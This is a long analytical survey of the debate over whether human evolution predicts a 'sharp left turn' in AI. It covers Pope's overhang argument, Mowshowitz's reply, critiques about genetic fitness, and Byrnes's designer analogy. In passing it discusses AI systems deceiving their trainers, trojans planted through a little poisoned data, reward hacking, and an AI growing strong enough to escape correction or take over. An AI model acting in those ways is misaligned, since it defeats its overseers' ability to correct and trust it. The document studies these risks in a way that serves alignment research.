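| None (Pope's own figures) | about 126,000 |
| A generation lasts 30 years | about 189,000 |
| A brain makes one update every ten seconds | about 6,300 |
| Culture keeps one part in a million | about 1,260 |
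| One generation of selection is worth 1,000 brain updates | about 126 |
| The last three changes together | about 0.06 |

Even if any one of the guesses were far too generous, culture would still be much faster than genes. But several moderate errors in the same direction would reverse the result, as in the bottom row, where genes are about 16 times faster. The value of *v* is the weakest point, because there is no common unit for the two kinds of update. A generation of selection shifts the frequencies of many genes across a whole population. A single brain update may be tiny and may repeat what a million other brains have already learned.

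The figure of 100,000 is an illustration, not a measurement. Pope's conclusion that culture changes faster than genes doesn't depend on it, since people went from sailing ships to the Moon in about 15 generations of 20 years. The size of the gap matters more for his next argument, that AI has no comparable gap.

The calculation also does not identify which species should make a sudden jump in capability. The researcher Jan Kulveit has objected that many animals pass learned behaviour to their young. Pope answers that these animals already pass on as much as they can. A young animal that learns hunting from its mother gets the same head start its mother had, so nothing builds up from one generation to the next. On this reading, *f* has to mean the share of learning that adds to a species' accumulated knowledge, and for most species it is close to zero.

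A commenter on Pope's post imagines a species that could pass all its knowledge from parent to child. Meerkats with this ability might still live like ordinary meerkats, only 30% better at it. The commenter calls the level a species would eventually reach this way its "knowledge ceiling", and doubts that this ceiling rose smoothly as human ancestors evolved. If it rose sharply at some point, then a change in brains did matter, and culture only let people reach a level that the new brains had made possible.

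Pope later wrote that the unused reserve, or overhang, was necessary for the human acceleration but not sufficient, and that a full explanation would include other conditions, such as a species that pays enough attention to its own members and does not live entirely in water. His argument about AI requires only that the overhang was necessary. If the human acceleration required an overhang, and AI development has none, then AI will not accelerate for that reason, whatever else the human case required.

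### Why Pope thinks AI has no such reserve

A developer who copied evolution would split their computing power among millions of small training runs, each with a slightly different design, and delete every trained network before making one small change to the design. Real developers instead train one big model, guided by scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's size, its data and its performance. Pope notes that this is the best way known to turn computing power into ability. He thinks AI developers have, in this sense, already taken the sharp left turn.

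AI developers also train each new model from scratch, but Pope replies that this wastes little, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before it. If the factor is ten, all earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on of the new model's budget, or 1/9. A developer who could reuse all of that computing power would gain 11%. If each model used only twice as much as the last, the sum would be 1, and reuse would double the new model's budget. Both gains are far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

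Pope also looks at attempts to build two-level training. One well-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning, used between 10 and 40 times as much computing power in its inner loop as in its outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop. OpenAI reported that it could not do much tuning on a model as large as GPT-4, and that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the tuning together used as much computing power as the final training run.

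These are good reasons to think that developers had no billionfold waste to eliminate in 2023, but they do not rule out large gains from a better learning method on the same hardware. Pope accepts that sudden progress could have other sources, and claims only that human history is no evidence for them.

### Three conditions and a car company

Pope lists what an AI developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn for the reasons humans had one:

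1. Deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer whose own loss function makes no mention of human values or objectives.
2. Give that inner optimizer billions of times more optimization power than the outer one.
3. Let it run freely, with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

Pope explains in the comments that he uses "inner optimizer" to mean the brain's learning rule, the process that adjusts its connections to predict better and gain more reward. That rule produces the intelligence a person ends up with. Hubinger and colleagues used the term differently, for a trained network that searches for plans.

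The first condition held for humans because fitness is nearly impossible to use as a reward. An animal's descendants appear long after the behaviour that led to them, many of them after its death. Selection instead produced brains that reward earlier steps, such as sex. This is also a standard technique in machine learning, called reward shaping. Developers, by contrast, can include what they want in the reward. Pope adds that human values should be an easier target than fitness, because they arose through learning from shaped rewards. That shows that a human brain with human rewards can acquire them, but it is weaker evidence about a neural network, which starts from a different design and learns from different rewards.

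The third condition held because selection provides no way to monitor children as they grow up and correct them, but developers can check and retrain a system as often as they like. In a later comment, Pope stresses that optimizing with access to a system's internals gives better control than optimizing without it, even for someone who has no idea how the system works. Gradient descent has that access, whereas selection can only keep or discard whole organisms.

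Pope compares meeting the three conditions to using landmines as a car's hubcaps. In his story, engineers want to build very reliable cars, and none of their prototypes has ever caught fire. Somebody warns that larger versions will tend to explode, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. The engineers still have to think about fuel tanks, but EVO-Inc.'s crash records won't help them. If they copied its precautions, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which wouldn't stop a fuel fire.

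The story explains Pope's principle well, but it assumes the point in dispute. Landmines are obviously unnecessary in a car, but it is an open question whether advanced AI needs a fast learner inside a slow optimizer. Some readers have since asked whether systems that reason at great length before they answer come close to meeting the three conditions.

### Two ways AI could still speed up

Pope describes two feedback loops that could still produce a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI ability. One is AI doing AI research, where progress would speed up sharply at about the time AI systems contribute more than people do. The other is AI improving its own training data. To get better at bioengineering, for example, a system might run and analyse biological experiments much faster than human scientists can.

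He expects either loop to be less abrupt than the human rise, because neither would suddenly release an optimizer many thousands of times faster than anything before it. Researchers can also experiment with both loops on existing systems. He also expects the gains to be narrower. In his account, human abilities became general because people spent many generations extending their knowledge into new fields, so an AI would need data from a field to become good at it.

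His argument that alignment would survive the first loop starts from the record of human researchers. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 possible pairs. One of the techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers supply the reward. A version developed on models trained under older scaling laws should transfer to models trained under newer ones. He does expect some trouble with other pairs. For example, a model that looks up documents as it writes might need different settings, and its behaviour would be harder to analyse. But he thinks ordinary engineering could deal with this, particularly as the people behind the advances made no effort to stay compatible with alignment work.

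Pope makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, because a new architecture may need new tools. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what individual parts of a network compute. He also calls for people to test the pairs by picking an alignment technique and an advance at random and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. He reports no such experiment himself, so his claim about the 88 pairs is an informed expectation.

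The advances on Pope's list are mostly better ways of training, such as more efficient use of hardware. A commenter on his post objects that the people Pope is answering use "an advance in capabilities" to mean a change in what a model can *do*. They fear that several new abilities will arrive together, including the ability to deceive the trainers. Showing that a reward method works with a new optimizer doesn't establish whether it works on a model that can recognize the method.

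Pope considers the second loop riskier. He thinks a model gets its values mostly from its data and very little from its architecture, so an AI that keeps choosing its own data could drift away from values people find acceptable. He still thinks the risk is manageable, for three reasons. First, training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. Second, models already train on hugely varied internet text, and if many parts of it could ruin alignment, current methods wouldn't work. Third, an AI can improve its data only so far before it needs new experiments. He is less sure about the longer-term effects of training models on the output of earlier models.

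The point about internet text is the least convincing. Another commenter notes that a small amount of training data can plant a trojan, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when it appears. Even if ordinary text is harmless on average, a system that selects its own data would not get an average sample.

### Two training runs

Pope separately objects to the part of the analogy about goals, which treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. He argues that no living person was trained in the ancestral environment. Each brain starts afresh and learns throughout life from rewards and its own failed predictions. A forager and a modern office worker are therefore the results of two training runs with much the same design but different data, so it is unsurprising that they behave differently. The worry about AI is that a single system will behave well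 in training and badly afterwards, and differences between two separately trained systems are not evidence for that.

Pope gives an AI version of this in the comments, in which a program searches for a reward function, *F*, such that AIs trained on *F* get high scores on another criterion, *C*. *F* corresponds to the brain's rewards and *C* to fitness. If *F* rewards only things that happened to accompany a high score on *C*, a new batch of AIs trained on *F* in a new environment will learn to pursue those things even where they no longer raise the score.

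The objection works well for differences that develop during childhood. Somebody who grows up with schools, salaries and small families learns different things than a forager does, and may want different things as a result.

This argument works less well for adults. A woman who was 35 when the contraceptive pill first went on sale had a brain that developed in a world without it. If she began taking it that month, she had not been retrained from scratch or yet received any reward from using it. She was a single system in a situation her training did not include, using what she already knew to get what she already wanted, and the pill let her do so without having another child.

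Pope could fairly answer that her brain never stopped learning, so she was not "deployed" like a model released with fixed parameters. But continued training is not a second run, and her first decision came before she had learned anything from the pill. A better answer for him is that her *learned* goals had not gone wrong, because she pursued the comforts and attachments that her brain had trained her to pursue. The mismatch was between those rewards and fitness, and it existed before she was born.

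That reply includes a concession to the other side, since Soares also holds that the drives never matched fitness and that new options only made this visible. The two sides still disagree about which process corresponds to AI training. If it is the brain's learning, the woman behaves as trained, but if it is natural selection, her drives were a proxy for fitness that failed when circumstances changed.

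### Mowshowitz's reply

Pope wrote that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and AI development lacks it, then there is no reason to refer to evolution at all when forecasting AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected this inference in an October 2023 reply, though he granted that some of Pope's distinctions were useful. He thought it would rule out almost every argument from past cases, because any two cases differ somewhere in their mechanisms.

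He asked readers to imagine that civilization had taken millions of years of steady progress and that people had consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. Anyone who learned of such a history would surely worry less about AI, so the actual history must be some reason to worry more.

He also thought the three conditions were too strict. In his view, it doesn't matter whether anyone creates an inner optimizer deliberately, and it need not be billions of times stronger if it is strong enough to escape correction. He thought the two feedback loops closely resembled culture, with AIs in place of people who teach other people. He wrote that if EVO-Inc. had also built the world's best cars, its hubcaps would be worth knowing about, because they would show that a successful company can overlook an obvious danger.

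Pope replied that Mowshowitz had repeatedly read narrow claims as broad ones. The three conditions describe a jump that happens for the *same* reasons as the human one, and Pope had never said that such a jump was the only way AI could go wrong. He also argued that a fast takeoff is not enough for a sharp left turn, which also requires existing alignment to break.

Soares treats the human jump as strong evidence that general factors make minds jump, because he considers it very likely if such factors exist and very unlikely otherwise. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain either way, because the waste in evolution would have produced it without any general tendency. The ratio of the two probabilities is then about 1, so the jump provides almost no evidence for such factors. Pope accepts that evolution and AI development share some causes, but thinks they support only trivial lessons, such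 as that more optimization power brings faster progress, or that a fresh system trained on different data will behave differently.

This holds only to the extent that we are sure of Pope's explanation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a general tendency would have made the human jump certain. Suppose also that, without one, the jump was certain if Pope's mechanism is right and had a 10% chance if it is wrong. Someone who starts at even odds on the general tendency ends up as follows:

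| Confidence in Pope's mechanism | Chance of the jump without a general tendency | Belief in a general tendency after seeing the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 80% | 82% | 55% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

Even at 80% confidence in the theory, which is high for a theory about human prehistory, the human case still raises the estimate from 50% to 55%. This supports Mowshowitz's objection to the word "no" in Pope's title, but the precedent is now much weaker evidence.

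Mowshowitz's imagined past, in which the human jump never happened, proves less than it seems to, because someone can reasonably change their mind a great deal on hearing of it and hardly at all on hearing of the real past. Pope thinks the jump was almost inevitable, and he told Mowshowitz that a world without one would break almost all his models of how optimizing processes gain abilities. Suppose the jump had a 99% chance of happening if optimizing processes have a general tendency to produce such jumps, and a 95% chance if they don't. Someone who gave that tendency a 50% chance of being real would drop to about 17% on learning that no jump had happened, but would rise only to 51% on learning that one had.

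The two men came closer to agreement in the comments that followed. Mowshowitz agreed that if evolution was bound to produce a jump, citing the jump as evidence is pointless, and people should discuss the mechanisms directly. He added that most people don't find those mechanisms obvious until they have looked at the human case, which is why people keep bringing it up.

Pope showed that a single precedent supports a forecast only through causes that the two cases share, so anyone who cites human history has to name the cause of the human jump and find it in AI. Mowshowitz showed that explaining the precedent reduces its weight only as far as we trust the explanation. The strength of the analogy also depends on how broadly one describes the cause. AI training has no close equivalent if the cause was the loss of each brain's knowledge at death. But if the cause was a fast learner gaining the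 ability to keep and build on what it learns, an AI that could do the same after its training ended would be a much closer match.

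## The case that humans still largely serve genetic fitness

Some critics dispute the part of the analogy about goals. They doubt that humanity has turned away from what natural selection favoured. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, points to the number of people alive. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research project AI Impacts, thinks selection favours something broader than genes. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, denies that fitness was ever a fixed target.

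All three critics mainly dispute the claim that human behaviour has stopped serving fitness. Cannell also partly disputes a separate claim, that humans never held fitness as a goal. The two claims differ because behaviour can serve fitness without aiming at it. For example, a nesting bird's urge to feed whatever begs serves its fitness unless a cuckoo has laid an egg in the nest, even though the bird doesn't have fitness as a goal.

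### Eight billion people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell judges the outcome of natural selection by a score, roughly the number of copies of the genes that define a species. He writes that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. Rough population figures support him, with about 8 billion people alive today and perhaps 300,000 chimpanzees, or about 27,000 people for every chimpanzee.

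Soares expects a disaster in which an AI with the wrong goals leaves its makers with nothing they value. Cannell thinks the equivalent in evolution would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. If that happened often, archaeologists should have found traces, such as ruined cities built by a relative of the elephant. Since they have found none, he concludes that evolution adapted the brain's safeguards along with its new abilities. He doesn't see condom use as a problem for this argument, because in many species most individuals never reproduce, and selection works through those failures.

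The missing ruins are weak evidence. Cannell himself notes that nobody would be here to discuss the question if our own ancestors had died out in this way. A commenter adds that there would also be no ruins if intelligent species hardly ever evolved. Even if half of all technological species stopped reproducing and vanished, we should not be surprised that the only one we know of has survived so far.

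### What relative fitness measures

Selection within a species depends on how individuals do compared with one another, which a head count doesn't measure. *Relative fitness* is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average:

$$w_i = \frac{n_i}{\bar{n}}$$

A person with two surviving children has a relative fitness of 2/2 = 1 if the average is two. If the average is eight, that person's relative fitness is 2/8 = 0.25, and their genes are becoming rarer.

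The average relative fitness of a whole population is always exactly 1. If every couple raises eight children, the population quadruples in a generation, and if every couple raises one, it halves, but everyone's relative fitness is 1 in both cases. Population growth therefore can't show that humans have high relative fitness.

The pseudonymous commenter TekhneMakre made this point to Cannell using an imaginary gene that helps its carriers but harms the whole species. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose couples raise three surviving children when nobody has the gene. Carriers always raise 10% more children than non-carriers, but as the gene spreads it lowers the number everyone raises, eventually by half. Once everybody carries it, a couple raises 3 × 1.1 × 0.5 = 1.65 children and the population shrinks. Selection still spreads the gene, because carriers raise more children than non-carriers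 at every stage. A gene with the opposite effects would make the population grow, but selection would remove it.

Cannell answers that groups and species compete too, so a gene that ruins its hosts can eventually disappear with them. TekhneMakre thinks nearly all the selection that shaped humans happened within populations. This is plausible, since individuals are born and die far more often than species form and go extinct.

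The verdict on humans therefore depends on what one counts:

| What one counts | How humans are doing |
|---|---|
| A gene variant's share of the gene pool | Some variants gain and others lose, so the species has no overall score |
| An individual's offspring, compared with the average | Many people raise far fewer children than they could |
| Members of the species | Extremely well so far |
| The species' total body mass | Better than other mammals, except cattle |
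| Anything that persists, with or without genes | Well so far, and perhaps extremely well if people settle other planets |

A commenter on Cannell's post suggested body mass as the measure. Cattle score high on this measure because people wanted beef and milk, and the cattle's own goals had little effect. A species can score high on any of these measures without having aimed to.

Cannell regards most of this as quibbling about definitions. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written dialogue with TekhneMakre, he argues that people have spent about 10,000 years reshaping the world to suit what they want, and that the world now contains vastly more human genes as a result. He concludes that any mismatch between what people want and genetic fitness must have done little harm to fitness. TekhneMakre replies that people developed technology for other reasons, and that technology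 gives power, which for a time also means more people. TekhneMakre adds that we can learn what people want only from what they do once they no longer need to pursue power first.

TekhneMakre conceded during the dialogue that it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with evolution's wishes, because evolution has no plans for the long-run future. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for the remaining claim that a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a mind that pursues another.

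### Existence as the target

*Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (Grace, 2023) responds to the common complaint that people who cared about spreading their genes would now have fifty children. Grace argues that natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, which includes genes that copy themselves but also memorable ideas, easily copied tools, and rocks at the bottom of mountains. By that standard humanity may be doing astonishingly well, because it has a fair chance of spreading to other stars and lasting an extremely long time. She finds it remarkable that our motives might lead there, since they evolved under conditions that ended long ago.

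She admits that this may not be the dictionary definition of natural selection. One commenter called it group selection under another name, because selection can favour individuals who are driving their own group to extinction. Another noted that, read broadly enough, every process serves existence, even one that ends in a cold, dead universe.

Another reply is that survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so we should expect humans to pursue them. We should expect the same of an AI with goals of its own. Grace's observation therefore supports a prediction that advanced AI will be good at continuing to exist, which should not reassure developers who wanted something else from it.

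### A target that keeps changing

Sotala accepts that people don't calculate their fitness, but he denies that selection optimized them for fitness. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and lets only those that look pale enough reproduce. In his example, each copy of the gene variant for pale wings leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the variant for dark wings leaves 32.5. The pale variant has higher fitness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness. She was optimizing for paleness, and the difference in fitness measures how strongly she favoured it.

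In the wild, the traits that selection favours keep changing. Soot from English factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths became common, and pale moths became common again when the air cleared. Selection can also lower the average fitness of a population. A bush that grows a trunk gains an advantage by shading its neighbours, but once all the plants have trunks, they all have less energy left for fruit.

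Sotala concludes that selection favoured many particular traits at different times, and that people have mostly kept them. Someone who trains an AI to classify pictures uses the same criterion throughout training, so Sotala expects the AI to stick to its task more reliably than humans stick to fitness.

A reply on the forum where he published this accepts most of the biology but not the conclusion. Dark wings spread when dark moths survive and reproduce better, not at random. The criterion is still survival and reproduction, even though the traits that meet it vary with the surroundings. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a program that learns Go by playing against versions of itself is always rewarded for winning, but the tactics that win change. A crude tactic works early on, then stops working once the opponents learn to defend against it.

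Sotala answered that selection on some bacteria reverses completely, favouring those that make a toxin, then those that don't, and later those that do again. But the toxin helps when neighbouring bacteria are vulnerable and wastes energy when they are all immune, so this too looks like one criterion that favours different traits as conditions change.

Sotala also points out that people limited their families long before the time when Yudkowsky says they broke with fitness, which was when they acquired contraception and much else in one burst. He cites anthropologists' reports that the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births recorded among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Cannell adds that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old. Foragers, who have to carry their young, tend to have fewer children than farmers, who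 can put theirs to work. On this view, small modern families come from an old mechanism for weighing children against other things.

That may be right, but it doesn't show that the mechanism still serves fitness. A forager who can carry only one small child may have more surviving children by spacing births widely, but a well-paid office worker who stops at one child could usually have raised several.

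Sotala makes a stronger case when he says the drives themselves have persisted. The desire for sex was never enough on its own, because children need years of care, so people also evolved a desire to have children and look after them. In a 2022 survey he cites, only 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children. The forum reply also accepts that the drives have persisted, because the argument about AI requires only that old drives have new consequences. Curiosity, altruism and fear of death are ancient, but they could not lead people to eradicate smallpox until recently.

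### Sperm banks and children without DNA

Soares had answered some earlier pushback in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, posted in October 2022. He distinguishes two claims. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that people don't literally optimize for fitness. The second, which is stronger, is that an AI that valued goodness only as much as people value fitness would produce a bad future.

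He defends the modest claim with thought experiments. In one, which extends his earlier point about good meals, somebody offers to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a better way of finding safe places and food. In another, somebody offers to kill a person and turn their atoms into a machine that does nothing but spread that person's genes. A fitness maximizer would gladly accept. An objector replied that in today's culture, accepting such offers would itself damage a person's fitness, so a maximizer would refuse. That is a fair caution about what people say in public, but readers can still consider their own reactions in private. *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a rebuttal on the same forum, fared badly in the discussion, and its author later withdrew the view.

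*A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book, adds that sperm and egg banks pay their donors. If people cared above all about spreading their genes, they would compete to donate and the banks could charge them. Cannell points out that some men go to great trouble to donate sperm for free, and that a few have committed crimes to father children this way. TekhneMakre accepts most of these examples but thinks such people are very rare. Their rarity is good evidence about what most people want, but weaker evidence about whether human drives generally serve fitness, because sperm banks are too recent for selection to have produced an urge to donate to them.

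Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. The person becomes immune to every illness, lives longer and keeps the same personality. They expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and that almost everyone would eventually accept it if it proved safe and cheap. They conclude that people like having children and families but don't care about propagating DNA.

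*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post that criticizes the book's use of evolution, replies that this confuses "gene" as a stretch of DNA with "gene" as a unit of heredity, whatever it consists of. Selection acts on genes in the second sense. An animal could easily store several spare copies of its genome in every cell. That would put more of its DNA in the world but produce no more offspring that resembled it, so it would gain no fitness. If children without DNA could still pass their parents' traits on to their own children, the parents would still have genetic fitness, carried by a different material.

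The thought experiment doesn't specify whether the new machinery carries traits from parent to child. If it does, the objection succeeds. If it doesn't, parents who accept the treatment end their genetic line. Many would probably still accept it, since people already love adopted children who carry none of their genes.

The post also repeats Pope's point that evolution produces genomes, not finished minds, and argues that no genome could make every adult want something as abstract as fitness, whatever their upbringing. It suggests that people with a stronger drive to reproduce might never have built an industrial civilization, which might have left fewer people alive today. A commenter replied that this is untestable, while birth counts show that humans have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could. The post argues that evidence from actual AI systems now outweighs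 the analogy, and compares using evolution instead to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of past wars. It does accept, as a weak conclusion from the human case, that a process selecting for one thing can produce a mind with other goals.

### What falling birth rates show

The United Nations estimates global fertility at 2.25 live births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990 (*World Population Prospects 2024*, 2024). This is the average number of children women would have if they all lived through their reproductive years and had children at a single year's birth rates (Our World in Data, 2026). It can therefore fall temporarily just because women are having children later.

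Where few children die, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself without migration. According to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026), UN figures put 131 of 237 countries and areas, home to about 68% of the world's people, below that level.

Global fertility may now have fallen below replacement too. In August 2026 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated it at no more than 2.19 children per woman for the year. They put the replacement level at about 2.20, since child mortality is higher in poor countries. They acknowledge that so small a gap could be measurement error, as Qazinform reports in *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056. The UN projects fertility of 2.23 for 2026 and a population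 peak of 10.29 billion in 2084.

If these trends continue, the count Cannell relies on will start to fall. He rejects predictions of human extinction as evidence because they assume the AI disaster that is in dispute. That objection doesn't apply to a forecast based on birth rates, which assumes nothing about AI. But the fall would be slow. If the world settled at 1.5 births per woman, each generation would be about 29% smaller than the last, and a population of nine billion would take about 31 generations, or more than 900 years, to shrink to the current number of chimpanzees.

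When a whole population has fewer children, its average relative fitness is still 1, and selection continues. One commenter on Cannell's post expects groups with large families, such as the Amish, to eventually outnumber everyone else. Suppose such a group makes up 1% of the population and its couples raise four children each, while all other couples raise two. If the children keep to their parents' ways, the group will be a majority after seven generations. Another commenter doubts that the children would do so, because fertility has fallen even in communities with strong beliefs about having children. Even if selection later raised fertility, that wouldn't mean today's small families had served their own genes.

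Birth rates are more informative about individuals if we compare them with how many children people could have had. Many couples who could afford three children have one. They will have as many grandchildren as a couple with three only if their child has three times as many children as each child in the larger family. This is evidence that such couples' behaviour doesn't maximize their fitness. It is weaker evidence about their goals, because people may have fewer children than they want when housing is expensive or their careers require long hours.

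### Which claim the sharp left turn needs

Humans almost certainly never held fitness as a goal. Biologists formulated inclusive fitness only in 1964, and hardly anyone who learns of it starts to live by it. Cannell objects that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted fitness as explicitly as anyone could at the time. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who debated him in the comments, agrees that the Sumerian's goal was about as close as one could reasonably hope for, but asks whether that is close enough. He thinks an AI system that came to pursue something merely correlated with what its trainers wanted would sometimes still produce what they wanted. But he expects many failures as a system gains the power to remake the world, because it will then reach situations where pursuing its goal no longer produces what its trainers wanted.

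Soares's sharp-left-turn argument requires that behaviour which once served the outer objective stops serving it as abilities grow. If an AI never shared its developers' goals but kept doing what they wanted, they would have little to fear, and its good behaviour in tests would be a fair guide to its later behaviour. The claim that the AI's goals differ from its developers' only helps to explain why its behaviour could change.

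The opportunities that individuals pass up support the claim about behaviour. The history of the species supports it much less, because the human population rose enormously as technology advanced. For the species, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a forecast that people will eventually trade their genomes for something they like better. One commenter on Soares's post argued that if humans colonized the galaxy, they would have to count as far better than other animals at spreading their genes, but guessed that this probably won't happen.

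Cannell's optimism about AI also depends on the species-level count, because he expects many AIs to share power. Suppose each AI cares one unit about people and ten units about a private aim unrelated to the other AIs' aims. Among 10,000 AIs, the concern for people adds up to 10,000 units, while the private aims largely cancel and leave about 10 × √10,000 = 1,000 units. The private aims cancel this way only if they are unrelated, and thousands of copies of one model would probably share theirs.

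Cannell is much less confident about the outcome if a single AI suddenly takes over the world, which he thinks is unlikely. He compares this to one medieval person seizing the world by magic, and gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness. When a commenter on the dialogue asked him about a lone superintelligence that cares about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible, Cannell said he would not call that a success. Soares's scenario also involves a lone system.

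## Analogies proposed in place of natural selection

Several critics of the evolution analogy think we can still learn something about AI from a different analogy. The analogies they propose differ mainly in who corresponds to the AI developer and whether that person continues to observe the process.

### How one person's values form

Before his 2023 post, Pope had proposed comparing AI training with a single human life. The brain's built-in rewards correspond to the reward function, a person's experiences to the training data, and the adult's values to whatever the trained AI pursues. Nothing in the comparison corresponds to the developer, because nobody chooses which experiences a brain finds rewarding.

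Pope's main reason for preferring the analogy with human learning is that gradient descent, like learning in a brain, directly adjusts the network that does the thinking, while natural selection does not. He argues that if we already know a person's learning process, rewards and surroundings, we learn nothing more about that person from knowing that natural selection favoured fitness. Human learning is also far easier to observe, because billions of people have formed values and researchers can watch this happen and run experiments, whereas our species evolved only once, under conditions we know poorly. Pope grants that humans are a tiny sample of the minds that could exist, but he thinks this problem is even worse for anyone who argues from evolution.

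He also argues that natural selection could not have given people fitness as a goal. Selection can only spread a trait that some individuals have more of than others, and since none of our ancestors had the concept of fitness, none of them could care about it more than others did. A language model, by contrast, learns the concept of honesty from many documents before anyone rewards it for being honest. The human case is therefore weak evidence about whether training can turn a concept the system already has into a goal.

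When he made the proposal, Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking about how a mind's goals relate to the process that shaped it. He gave human evolution 4% and the rest to other evidence, such as economics, microbial ecology and machine learning results. He later wrote that he had shifted much of the weight to machine learning.

He draws the fairly hopeful conclusion that an AI would end up valuing things that resemble what its training rewarded, and that greater ability alone would not make those values alien. Someone who grew up fond of dogs probably doesn't want a future without them, and he thinks enormous power would not change that. He doesn't claim that people pursue reward itself, since most would refuse to press a button that flooded their brain with reward if it also killed a member of their family.

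Nobody has ever had the power Pope imagines giving the dog lover, so the human record does not include the case that matters most. He concedes that many people would harm themselves by recklessly altering their own minds. One commenter objected that people also value doing what is right, and even professional philosophers disagree about what that is, so an AI could learn any of several versions. Pessimists can also use the button example. A person who refuses to press the button is keeping attachments formed earlier in life, although the brain's reward system would favour something else. The same behaviour in an AI would be good news only if training had produced the right attachments.

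In a comment on *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Charlie Steiner suggests that future systems may do a lot of meta-learning, a form of two-level optimization, in which case natural selection might be the better model after all.

### The designer who went away

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it. He compares the human genome to the code a programmer writes, a person's learning to the training run, and an adult to the trained system. In this analogy, natural selection is at most an automated search for a few good settings in the code. He invents a demigod called Ev to be the code's author.

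Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago, when real people already had roughly modern bodies and intelligence. She wants each person to spread their genes about as well as possible, given how everyone else behaves. She gives the brain a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives for it to learn from, such as an aversion to injury and a reward for sweet food that depends on hunger. She tries out groups of people in Africa and adjusts the design until they do well, then leaves and comes back in 2025.

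People still have all the drives that evolution gave them, as Sotala would point out, since they still like sugar and sex. But someone designing those drives could not have foreseen that some people would care intensely about the position of Jupiter or a particular tattoo. People take Ozempic to suppress their evolved hunger and Adderall to change how they pay attention. The taste for novelty and fine views evolved because it led people to explore their surroundings, and some now satisfy it with video games at home.

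Byrnes thinks these changes tend to satisfy innate drives more directly. Nothing in Ev's Africa did so as directly as ice cream, television, puppies or fentanyl. He likens this to reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to collect its reward without doing what the reward was for. He stresses that individuals often resist, and says that he has no wish to take cocaine, for example. But he thinks a culture with enough time and technology tends to move toward satisfying its members' drives more directly. So far, technology has done little to satisfy our social drives in this way, and most people's deepest values still concern other people. He worries that artificial companions could change that.

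Byrnes declines to say whether Ev should be pleased. If people gave up their DNA, much as in Yudkowsky and Soares's thought experiment, a designer who cared about heredity in any form might not mind, while one who cared about DNA itself would be horrified. Either designer would have built exactly the same people in Africa. Byrnes can therefore avoid the dispute between Cannell and Soares over whether humans have remained aligned with genetic fitness, because his argument requires only that Ev was surprised. Developers may be similarly surprised by the goals their systems develop, and he sees no reason to assume that the surprise will be pleasant.

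One could object that a smarter, more careful designer than Ev would have expected the ice cream. Byrnes hopes that developers will do better, but he thinks some of them are careless about the drives they propose to install, and that the ice cream looks predictable mainly in hindsight. A system that can invent technology will have options its developers never considered.

A stronger objection, from a commenter on his post, is that Ev gave her humans a few crude drives, while language models learn from millions of anecdotes about how people felt, from court judgments and from many works of philosophy, and developers can also write out in detail how a model should behave. Byrnes answers that a detailed specification doesn't settle whether a motive will survive once a system keeps changing its own ideas and options. His reply is fair, but the commenter has found a gap in the story. Ev rewarded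 sweetness and punished injury in the hope that fitness would follow, and never tried to make people want fitness itself. A developer can at least try to train the goal directly, and human history doesn't show how such an attempt turns out.

### How a population changes its own world

Ev's humans met new situations mostly because they created them. Byrnes thinks that open-ended progress of this kind takes three ingredients:

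1. People generate new ideas and pass them on.
2. They select the ideas that are true or useful.
3. They accumulate what they have selected, and build further ideas on top of it.

Byrnes illustrates this with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new information. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, also improved without new data, but it had a built-in simulator that recognized checkmate and so gave it perfect feedback. Software that checks formal proofs can do the same for mathematics. No such checker exists for law, military strategy or running a business. People make progress there partly by testing ideas against events and partly by what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Discernment improves with practice,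 even when no one supplies the right answers.

Byrnes sees some truth in the possible objection that fields without a checker have mostly been a mess for fifty years, but his argument requires only that selection happen somehow, whether by experiment or by thought.

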